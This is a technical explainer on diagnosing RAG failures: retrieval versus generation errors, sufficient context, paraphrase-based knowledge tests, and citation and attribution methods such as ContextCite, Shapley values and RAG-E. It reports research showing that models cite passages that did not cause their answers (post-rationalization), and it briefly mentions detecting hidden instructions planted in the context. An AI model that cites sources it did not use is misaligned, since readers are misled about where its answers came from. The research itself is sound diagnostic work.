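The rule calls every case of low recall a retrieval failure. In systems that write their own search queries, however, a passage can be missing because the model never searched for it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass. A model that settles on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, may search only for Nell's marriage. The retriever could return the passages about Douglass from the collection, but the model never searches for them. In the log, this looks the same as a retriever that cannot find the passage.

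Wei and colleagues separated the two possibilities by keeping the retriever and documents the same and changing only how the model tracked its search. They gave it a checklist of the parts of the question that were still unanswered. If the system found a passage only with the checklist, the retriever had been able to reach that passage all along. On 1,000 questions that require several searches, the number of wrong answers with a missing passage fell from 382 to 234. With a second retriever, it fell from 383 to 274. A passage that stayed missing wasn't necessarily out of the retriever's reach, because a query that nobody tried may still find it.

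The total number of wrong answers hardly changed, going from 551 to 533 with the first retriever and from 577 to 572 with the second. As the missing passages were retrieved, more of the failures came from answering too early, misusing the evidence or declining to answer. Some of this shift comes from the labelling, because the checklist exposed premature answers that would otherwise have counted as missing evidence. Even so, the shift suggests that many of the original errors had more than one cause. Low context recall is therefore a reliable description of what happened, but it poorly predicts how many answers a better search would correct.

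### Sufficient context

Context recall requires a reference answer, which a live system doesn't have for new questions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the question and the context. A context is sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context. The answer must be the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born, and the context must settle it, but it need not be true. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient.

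Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts, then tested whether software could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched the human labels in 93 percent of cases when given instructions and one worked example. A check for whether the reference answer appeared in the context matched them in 81 percent. The labels are yes or no, which loses some information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer.

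Joren and colleagues used Gemini as a rater to sort the questions in three datasets by whether the context was sufficient to answer them. When it was insufficient, leading models of 2024 still answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases. The researchers think the models had mostly learned these answers in training. In other cases, a model could guess between two options, or the passages contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from training. Some cases were mistakes by the rater. The models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, usually more often than they declined to answer.

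Both findings weaken the inference that poor retrieval caused an error. Suppose a system gets 50 of 100 questions wrong when the context is insufficient and 20 of 100 wrong when it is sufficient. The decision rule would attribute all 50 errors in the first group to retrieval. But if the two groups are equally difficult, the system would still get about 20 of those 100 questions wrong with perfect retrieval, so better retrieval would have prevented only about 30 of the 50 errors. Under the same assumption, if e₁ is the error rate with insufficient context and e₂ the rate with sufficient context, better retrieval would prevent roughly (e₁ − e₂) / e₁ of the errors made with insufficient context. This estimate applies to the group as a whole, and the scores don't show which individual errors better retrieval would prevent.

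The strength of this inference also depends on the prompt. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the prompt restricted the model to answering from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer many of the questions without context. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team when it had no context, but answered that there was not enough information when retrieval had missed. Under such a prompt, a missing passage almost guarantees a failure, so it is reasonable to attribute the failure to retrieval. If the prompt lets the model use what it learned in training, the same low recall is much weaker evidence that retrieval caused the failure.

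### Wrong answers and refusals

A model that lacks the evidence for an answer should decline to give one, so that the user can see that retrieval failed. Joren and colleagues found that adding retrieved text made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it. The rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4 to 31.2 percent for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that simply having context may make a model more confident. But the rates cover all questions, including those that the retrieved text made answerable, so some of the fall is desirable.

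Newer results suggest the opposite for questions that are unanswerable. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that appeared after the cut-off date of the document collection. Some models could run with or without extended reasoning, which gave 40 configurations. Without retrieval, the models correctly said that they lacked the answer in 17.1 percent of cases on average. One round of retrieval raised this to 56.4 percent, and the increase was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 configurations. Allowing up to two more searches lowered it to 46.4 percent and barely improved accuracy on answerable questions.

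When a model denied that the thing it was asked about existed, Thakur and colleagues did not count this as an admission. For example, one model was asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides and replied that no such item existed, so it would provide zero, but the right answer was four. The result on retrieval also held when they counted such denials as admissions.

Other work from 2026 confirms that the effect varies with the model and the setup. In *MuninAI* (2026), one Qwen model declined to answer 22.6 percent of questions without retrieval and 74.9 percent when given a fixed set of search results, and its overall accuracy fell. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many models gave plausible answers without evidence and that some declined even though the evidence was sufficient. Retrieved text therefore does not necessarily make a 2026 model more likely to answer without enough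 evidence.

None of these studies repeats the measurement behind the figure of 35 to 62 percent, but *DeclineCraft* suggests that recent models still make many mistakes when given the right passage. For 91 percent of its answerable questions, the retriever returned the passage the question was based on, yet the average accuracy score was 68.5 percent. Even if every answer without that passage scored zero, those failures would account for only 9 of the 31.5 points lost.

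### A faithful answer from an old page

The table below applies the decision rule to the shop assistant's one-sentence answer, which gives 30 days. The reference answer is 14 days, and the judge is strict.

| Cause | What the model received | Context recall | Faithfulness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fabrication | The current laptop page | 1 | 0 | Generation failure |
| (b) Retrieval failure | The page on phones | 0 | 0 | Retrieval failure |
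| (c) Staleness | The old laptop page | 0 | 1 | Retrieval failure |
| (d) Literal compliance failure | The general terms of sale | 0 | 1 | Retrieval failure |
| (e) Missing execution step | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Retrieval failure |

Four of the five histories get the same verdict. That verdict is correct for (b), but it is correct for (c) only if the new laptop page was in the collection. In (d), the verdict would change if the laptop page had also been in the context. Both scores would then be 1, and a reviewer following the rule would suspect the reference answer or the judge, although the fault is in the prompt.

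The scores can't reveal history (c) if the answer key is also out of date. The old page then supports the old reference answer, so context recall, context precision and faithfulness are all 1, and the grader marks "30 days" as correct. A corrected assistant that finds the new page and answers "14 days" would fail the same test, and its context recall of 0 would wrongly suggest a retriever fault. Updating the key corrects recall and precision, but faithfulness doesn't change because it compares the answer only with the page the model received.

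The test for sufficient context doesn't detect the old page either, because context can count as sufficient even when its answer is wrong. The test might flag the problem if the model had received both laptop pages instead of only the old one, since Joren and colleagues treat contradictory information as insufficient unless the context shows which version applies. Models are not good at noticing such errors by themselves. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) created a similar situation by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Telling small models to decline when the evidence was unreliable did not solve the problem. A date on the old laptop page might have warned a careful reader, but none of these scores takes dates into account.

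## Asking again in other words to test what the model knows

Scores for retrieval and generation show what the model received and wrote, but not whether it could have answered correctly from its training alone. The right fix often depends on that. A model that never learned the fact needs a document that contains it, while a better prompt may be enough if the model learned the fact but missed it this time.

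### The closed-book test

The simplest check is to ask the question again without any documents. Researchers call this a closed-book test, because the answer can come only from the model's weights. If the model answers correctly without the documents but not with them, something in the context probably caused the error.

A single closed-book answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the model may answer differently the next time. The software builds a reply one piece of text at a time, and with greedy decoding it always picks the most probable next piece. Otherwise it picks at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable pieces.

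Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, therefore asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with some randomness. If the right answer never appeared, they counted any error as ignorance. If it appeared all six times, they assumed the model knew the fact. They excluded questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

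They then tried to make three small models fail on questions the models knew, by adding text before the question. The mildest addition asked for factual and precise answers, and the harshest was a set of other questions with false answers. The models then got 4 to 24 percent of the known questions wrong, depending on the model and the added text. One model had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked it to be factual and precise.

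Instructing the models to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, but only about 1 to 3 percent of those they made from ignorance. The study's design explains part of this gap, since one more sentence in the prompt is unlikely to help a model answer a question it has failed six times in a row. The study also started with questions for which it was clear whether the model knew the answer, whereas a developer starts with one wrong answer and doesn't know which kind of error it is.

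### Three labels for a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues begin with the wrong answer. Let c₀ be the original prompt and V a finite set of other ways to ask the same question. Each member of V combines a paraphrase, an instruction (such as to output only the answer) and a decoding setting, and none may add a hint. If the reply to c₀ is wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** the model gives the right answer under at least one condition in V.
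- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model is never right, but under at least one condition, including c₀, it says that it is unsure or declines to answer.
- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer under every condition and never expresses doubt.

The first name comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false accounts some patients with brain damage give in place of missing memories.

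The labels depend on the size of V, the set of equivalent prompts tried. One right answer is enough to label a question a semantic illusion, while a confabulation requires failure under every condition. Adding a paraphrase can therefore change a confabulation to a semantic illusion, but not the reverse. This makes the measured confabulation rate an upper bound on the rate that trying every equivalent prompt would give.

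A question can also move from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, and this was the larger shift in Kim and colleagues' data. With ten paraphrases and three instructions that asked only for an answer, 62 percent of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations and 2 percent expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added a fourth instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent, while semantic illusions changed little, at 64 percent. This fits the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) that training and evaluation reward models for guessing over admitting uncertainty.

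The models had learned nothing between the two measurements, so the confabulation rate of 4 percent cannot be an upper bound on missing knowledge, although Kim and colleagues call it one. An upper bound must also include the questions on which the models expressed uncertainty, because no prompt recovered the right answer to those either. The combined rate barely changed, from 38 to 36 percent.

### One question and ten paraphrases

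To find out how many paraphrases the test needs, Kim and colleagues labelled questions using 30 paraphrases each, then repeated the labelling with smaller samples. With about ten paraphrases, the labels agreed with those from the full set at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. They recommend using ten paraphrases with greedy decoding or a low temperature, and checking that the labels are stable on one's own data.

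Suppose a model answers "the Pacific" when asked which ocean the Java Trench is part of. A developer writes ten paraphrases of the question, such as "In which ocean does the Java Trench lie?" and "Name the ocean that contains the Java Trench." A version that mentioned the south coast of Java would not count, because it would add a hint. The developer gives the model each paraphrase without any documents and compares the ten replies with the right answer, the Indian Ocean.

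| Ten replies | Label |
|---|---|
| "Pacific" eight times, "Indian" twice | Semantic illusion |
| "Pacific" nine times, "I'm not sure" once | Expressed uncertainty |
| "Pacific" ten times | Confabulation |
| "Pacific" six times, "Atlantic" four times | Confabulation |

As the last row shows, a model can get the label "confabulation" even when its wrong answers differ. If an eleventh paraphrase produced "Indian", the label in either of the last two rows would change to "semantic illusion".

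A model can get ten paraphrases of a question wrong and still answer others correctly. For one of the two models that Kim and colleagues tested, the median question among its semantic illusions got a right answer under only 13 percent of the variants, or about 4 in 30. If exactly 4 of 30 paraphrases get a right answer, a random ten will include none of them about 18 percent of the time, and the error will look like a confabulation.

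The paraphrases could also have given the answer away. To check this, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to the right answer after a paraphrase and after the original question. The average difference was close to zero, both for questions the model got right after at least one paraphrase and for those it got wrong after every paraphrase. Even a faithful paraphrase may succeed only because the original question was ambiguous, in which case the original wording caused the wrong answer.

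### Which repairs worked on which errors

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions from two public datasets. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or labels.

Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of the confabulations they flagged, while methods that change how the model generates its answer, or check the answer afterwards, corrected almost none. Outside knowledge worked better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't contain the missing fact.

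The next table gives average results for the seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. A higher hallucination score means that the method rates the answer as more likely to be a hallucination.

| Measure | Instructions used for labelling | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score (0 to 1) | Answer only | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
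| Hallucination score (0 to 1) | "I don't know" also allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed | Answer only | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed | "I don't know" also allowed | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected | Answer only | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Flagged errors corrected | "I don't know" also allowed | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

These methods repaired almost a third of the semantic illusions they flagged but very few errors of the other types. That difference is clear, but the detection figures are much less certain because miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points.

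The detectors gave their highest scores to questions labeled as expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, since a model that admits doubt is not hallucinating. But the label describes a question across all conditions, while the detectors use only the original prompt. When the researchers allowed "I don't know", the share of expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent, so the models had answered most of these questions wrongly and without expressing doubt under the other instructions. Flagging such an answer identifies a confident false statement, which is what a detector's users want.

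Performance also seemed to depend on the type of signal a detector used. Detectors that look for doubt in the model's words were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal state found the most confabulations. This ranking is tentative because each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group.

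One objection is that the result is circular. If a confabulation is defined as an error that no change of prompt corrects, methods that change the prompt are bound to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only for labelling, and that the gap also appears with methods that do not paraphrase. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but the labels still sort questions by whether the model can produce the right answer, and almost any intervention will help more when it can. The experiment shows that the labels predict which errors are easy to fix, but not that missing knowledge explains the difference.

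### How often researchers skip the test

Kim and colleagues audited the definitions in 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and also recorded whether researchers had tried other prompts. Their main analysis covered the 31 papers that defined hallucination as a factual error and addressed its relation to uncertainty. Of these, 14 concluded that fixing at least some errors required new knowledge, from outside sources or retraining. Eleven of the 14 had not tested whether the errors persisted when the prompt changed.

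The pattern is similar across all 91 papers. By the audit's classification, 48 concluded that new knowledge was needed, and 41 of those had not tried other prompts. The other 43 reduced errors without new knowledge, and 34 of them had tried other prompts.

These figures overstate the neglect somewhat. The category "not tested" includes papers to which the question did not apply, and several of the 48 papers introduce datasets or study summaries of a supplied document. Still, a researcher who never rephrases the question cannot know how many errors this easier fix would have removed, and neither can a developer who responds to a wrong answer by adding documents.

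### When one right answer is luck

The more attempts a model gets, the riskier it is to count a single success as knowledge. If each attempt is an independent guess with probability g of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. For g = 0.05 and ten attempts, that is 40 percent. Kim and colleagues' largest test without the "I don't know" instruction combined 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings, or 450 conditions. With that many attempts, even guesses with a 1 percent chance of being right would almost certainly produce at least one right answer. The actual risk is lower because real attempts are not independent; a model tends to repeat its most likely guess.

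Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how often guessing alone gives the right answer to factual questions. They built a baseline that ignores the individual question and lists the most common answers to questions of that type. With enough attempts, up to 1,000 per question, this list contained the right answer more often than the models' own replies did. In one of their examples, the question is which land mammal has the longest tail, and anyone who keeps naming land mammals will eventually say "giraffe".

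The answer to the shop assistant's question is even easier to guess, since many shops set the return period at 14 or 30 days. A model that had learned nothing about this shop might well answer "14 days" to one of ten paraphrases, and the developer would wrongly record a semantic illusion.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic reading. It tests 13 models on paraphrased questions with deterministic decoding and treats a correct answer to any version as a sign of latent knowledge. In some cases, this raised the share of questions a model got right by 30 percentage points over the original wording alone.

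They then had seven models paraphrase each question before answering, to bring out this knowledge. Six gave more right answers, but the gains were mostly small and often came with many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5, for example, declined to answer far less often, so its right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent and its wrong ones from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. For models like this one, much of what looks like latent knowledge may be more frequent guessing.

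A stricter rule reduces the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collect eight replies to each question and count the answer as known only if more than half of the gradable replies are right. Under a rule like this, at least half of Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions would no longer count as known, because the median question got a right answer under only 13 or 17 percent of the variants, depending on the model.

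Another option is to compare the right answer with wrong ones. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures whether a model ranks right answers above plausible wrong ones. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores multiple-choice questions by giving every option, including the wrong ones, its most favourable wording. In the Java Trench example, two replies of "Indian" would be stronger evidence that the model knows the answer if the other eight named several different oceans than if all eight said "Pacific".

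### Stored facts that no paraphrase reaches

The test can also miss a fact that the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source text up to the point where the answer would appear and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. The strongest models reproduced 95 to 98 percent of the facts this way, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they had to answer ordinary questions about them directly.

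Reasoning helped much more than rewording. When models trained to reason worked through a question before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For facts they had not stored, the figure was at most 20 percent. Wording the question more naturally, rather than close to the source text, made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

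That is compatible with Faghih and colleagues' findings because the two groups measured different things. In Faghih and colleagues' data, using the most common result across paraphrases instead of the original reply changed GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on one set of questions by only 0.1 percentage points. The result changed for 14 percent of the individual questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Calderon and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores, where such changes would hardly show.

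Kim and colleagues' instructions ask for short answers, and one forbids any explanation, so the model has little room to reason. Their "confabulation" label may therefore cover many facts that the model could recall if it reasoned first. Before concluding that a model lacks a fact, a developer should also let it reason before answering, again without documents.

### Old facts and other models

Rephrasing a question cannot show whether a wrong answer was fabricated or came from outdated knowledge in the model's weights. The shop's assistant could answer "30 days" to every wording in either case, and the test would label both cases "confabulation" because it compares replies only with the current answer.

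*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) mostly uses questions whose answers the model cannot know, so ignorance does not have to be inferred from repeated failure. These questions concern invented entities, events after the model's training or details missing from a supplied document. The rest of the 3,000 questions ask about real but very obscure facts. Scores for handling the questions honestly ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models, even though nearly all the models could extract facts from a document that contained them. A developer can use such a score to judge how readily a model invents answers, but not to find the cause of a particular wrong answer.

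The labels also apply to only one model. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that pairs of models knew, dividing the number known to both by the number known to at least one. This overlap was about 0.8 for one set of questions and 0.6 for another. For errors that the models made despite knowing the answer, the overlap was 0.1 to 0.36, even among questions that both models knew. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to run the paraphrases again.

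## Tracing an answer to a passage or to the model's memory

Paraphrasing a question can show that a model is able to recall a fact, but not whether a particular answer came from memory or from a retrieved passage. The citations that many RAG systems put after each statement don't reliably show this either, because a cited passage may agree with a statement without having caused it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds text that caused the model to make it and is the kind a developer needs when looking for a fault.

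### Citations that do not show the source

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and influenced the model in making it. This is stricter than the faithfulness score, which measures only support. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a passage that supports this and cites it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct, so a reader who checks it can't tell that the answer came from memory.

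In one test, researchers took short statements that the model Command R+ had cited, added them to other passages and asked the model again. It cited the altered passage in 57 percent of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12 percent when the passage was random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still in the context.

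This happened for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and 3 percent on a set about web pages. Without the planted words, the model did not cite these passages for the same claims. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding right answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful. These rates are well below the 57 percent that Wallat and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the planted statement.

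Both experiments show that a citation can depend on matching words, but not where the answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test this by changing facts in the passages. For example, if the passages and the answer both give the year 1982, the researchers change it to 2005 throughout the passages and ask again. A model that now answers "2005" took the year from the passages, and one that still answers "1982" took it from memory. They discard cases where the answer gives both years or neither.

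By this test, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models to 13.3 percent for the largest. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7 percent. The rates were roughly twice as high in an earlier version of the test, in which the researchers had edited the passages but not their titles.

Brink and colleagues object to tests of this kind because a passage that contradicts the model's memory creates a conflict, and the result may show only how the model resolves it. The data from Abbas and colleagues support this objection. The largest Qwen model kept to its memory in 8.5 percent of cases when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 17.6 percent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of all cases, the same model repeated the false value but also gave the value it remembered and said the source seemed wrong. These rates therefore don't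 directly measure how often a model relies on memory when the passages are unaltered.

The finding about citations is firmer. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the statements from memory had a citation, about the same share as for statements from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a statement could not tell the two groups apart. Abbas and colleagues argue that no such check could, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument for ordinary passages, but in their experiment the edit had removed the right value from every passage, so a careful checker should have detected that the cited text contradicted the statement. The checks failed partly because the small models used for them read dates poorly.

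### Removing passages

If a passage caused an answer, the answer should become less likely without it. ContextCite turns this idea into scores as follows:

1. Choose a statement in the answer and record the probability that the model gives to exactly those words.
2. Remove a random selection of passages or sentences from the context and measure the probability of the same words again.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times, with a different selection each time.
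4. Fit a simple model that predicts the probability from which passages were present.

The simple model is linear. If p is the probability of the statement, and vᵢ is 1 when passage i is present and 0 when it is not, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢ is the score for passage i. LASSO, the fitting procedure, pushes small weights to zero, which is suitable here because most statements depend on only a few parts of the context. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

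Suppose the shop's assistant receives the page on phones, the old laptop page and a page on postage. The first two give 30 days, and so does the reply. Each row of this table holds with or without the postage page.

| Pages on returns in the context | Probability of "30 days" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Phone page and old laptop page | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Phone page only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Old laptop page only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
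| Neither | 0.20 | −1.39 |

Three passages allow only eight combinations, so the developer can try them all. The weight of the phone page is then the average log-odds with it minus the average without it: (2.94 + 2.20)/2 − (2.20 − 1.39)/2 = 2.17. The old laptop page also gets 2.17 and the postage page gets 0. (LASSO would make the two large weights slightly smaller.)

Removing one passage at a time would have been misleading here. Without the phone page, the probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, because the old laptop page still gives the same figure. Removing only the laptop page also has little effect, so a developer might conclude that neither page mattered. Removing several passages at once avoids this mistake.

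Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models and three datasets. With 32 removals, it predicted the effect of removing text at least as well as methods based on attention weights or on similarity of meaning. When they planted hidden instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the strongest influence more than 95 percent of the time. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, removing text can still identify that sentence, even though no text supports the false statement.

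When a model answers from memory, every weight should be close to zero, but checking for this is a weak test in practice. Abbas and colleagues used their altered passages to test ten methods and measured each by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen statement from memory than to a randomly chosen one from the passages. Removing one passage at a time scored only 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model, while guessing would score 0.5.

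One reason may be that a model can both remember a fact and read it in a passage. Suppose a passage gives a date that the model already knows. Removing the passage hardly changes the probability of the answer, which suggests that the answer came from memory. But if someone changes the date in the passage, the model may repeat the new date, which shows that it was reading the passage.

The best signal, which compared the model's probabilities for the exact word in question with and without the passages, had an average AUROC of 0.79. But Abbas and colleagues say it measures what information the model had stored rather than what it used. It is also not accurate enough to act on, because answers from memory are rare. If 8 percent of 1,000 statements come from memory, a detector that flags 70 percent of those and 25 percent of the rest would flag 56 statements from memory and 230 from the passages,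 so about four in five flags would be wrong.

### Dividing the credit

When two passages both push the model towards the same answer, someone has to decide how to divide the credit. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, offer a standard rule. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one at a time, and noting how much each addition changes the probability of the answer. The Shapley value of a passage is its average effect over all possible orders. If D is the set of k passages and v(S) is the probability of the answer when the model receives only the passages in S, the value of passage i is

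φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of passages that does not include i, and |S| is the number of passages in S. The second bracket is the effect of adding passage i to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before i.

In the shop example, the phone page raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.90 if it is added before the old laptop page, and from 0.90 to 0.95 if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.70 and 0.05, or 0.375. The old laptop page has the same value, and the postage page has a value of 0. The values add up to 0.75, the difference between the probability with all three passages and with none.

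Calculating Shapley values exactly takes twice as many versions of the context with every added passage, and 1,024 versions for ten passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximation that needs fewer versions, as part of RAG-E, a tool that examines the retriever and the generator together. RAG-E tests at most ten versions per passage, so at most 100 for ten passages. It chooses them in opposite pairs, so if one version contains passages 1 to 4, its partner contains the rest. It then estimates the Shapley values from a small random sample of the results, does this 200 times without further calls to the model, and averages the estimates. RAG-E keeps the wording of the original answer fixed so that it always measures the probability of the same words.

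For the retriever, RAG-E uses a different method, Integrated Gradients. It replaces the words of a text with a placeholder for unknown words, then moves back to the real text in 100 steps. At each step, it measures how strongly each word affects the similarity between the question and the passage. The sum over the steps is the word's contribution, and the contributions of all the words add up to the difference between the passage's score and the placeholder text's score. Randl and colleagues found that two modern retrievers still relied heavily on nouns and on words shared with the question. Such a retriever could easily rank a phone page with the words "return within" above a laptop page with different wording.

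RAG-E then compares the two sets of scores. It counts a passage as used if the passage gets at least 1.5 times the generator credit it would get under an equal split. The alignment score, WARG, is the average retriever score of the used passages minus that of the unused ones, divided by the largest difference possible for that number of used passages. A value of 1 means the generator used exactly the passages the retriever ranked highest. Suppose five passages have retriever scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the generator used the first and third. The averages are 0.75 and 0.50, a difference of 0.25. The largest possible difference, from using the top two, is about 0.42, so WARG is 0.25 / 0.42, or 0.6.

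Randl and colleagues tested two retrievers with three generators of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They sampled 200 questions from PopQA, which asks for single facts, 100 from QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers, and 100 from TREC CAsT, a set of conversational searches. Each generator received ten passages. The next table shows how often the retriever's top-ranked passage was not among the three that most influenced the generator ("wasted retrieval"). It also shows how often the passage that most influenced the generator was not among the retriever's top three ("noise distraction"). The ranges cover the six retriever-generator pairs.

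| Dataset | Wasted retrieval | Noise distraction |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 40.5–77.5% | 31.5–83.0% |
| TREC CAsT | 32.0–47.0% | 30.0–48.0% |
| QAMPARI | 16.0–41.0% | 15.0–44.0% |

If a generator ranked ten passages at random, the retriever's first choice would fall outside the generator's top three 70 percent of the time. Two of the three generators, Llama and Qwen, had rates of 72 to 77.5 percent on PopQA, so their use of the passages was almost unrelated to the retriever's ranking.

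The scores don't show that the retriever was right and the generator wrong, although the names "wasted retrieval" and "noise distraction" suggest it. If the retriever ranked the phone page first and the current laptop page fifth, a generator that used the laptop page would answer correctly and still count under both headings. On two of the datasets, answers that contained a correct label had high alignment more often than low alignment. Randl and colleagues still warn against reading high alignment as evidence that an answer is true, because the generator can align perfectly with a retriever that found the wrong page.

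### Reading the model's activations

Removal and Shapley values use only the model's inputs and outputs. A third approach looks at its activations, the numbers that pass between its parts while it writes. In each of the model's layers, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge, adds to the result. Reading the activations requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a commercial model usually don't have.

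*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, studied cases in which the passages were accurate but the model contradicted them or added unsupported statements. It used two scores. The External Context Score measures how similar the activations for the word being written are to those for the parts of the context that an attention head focuses on most. The Parametric Knowledge Score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the word probabilities calculated from the model's activations.

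In a Llama 2 model, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. The feed-forward blocks in the later layers contributed more to hallucinated answers than to truthful ones. ReDeEP therefore predicts a hallucination when the knowledge score is high and the context score is low. On RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled answers, its better version reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 on three Llama models. The best competing methods scored 0.71 to 0.81, so separating the two sources helped only a little. When the researchers strengthened the relevant attention heads and weakened the feed-forward blocks, GPT-4o judged the answers somewhat more truthful.

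In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through the whole model. They built an attribution graph for each answer. Each node is a word at a particular layer, and each link shows how much one node contributed to another. To calculate the links, they replaced the feed-forward blocks with simpler substitutes and held the attention patterns fixed, which makes the contributions add up. They compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama-3 8B on each of three datasets whose questions require facts from several passages, and got similar results with Qwen-3 8B.

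In wrong answers, the evidence travelled along shorter paths than in correct ones and connected fewer of the words. There were more isolated fragments, and a few nodes carried most of the influence. Wrong answers also relied more on the early layers and involved less activity in the middle layers, where a model combines information from different words.

Guo and colleagues then tested Llama on 667 questions with a mixture of useful and distracting passages. When it answered correctly, more of the influence in the early layers ran between the words of the question, whereas when it was wrong, more ran from the question straight to answer words that matched the retrieved text. They interpret this as the model using text that resembles the question before it has worked out what the question means.

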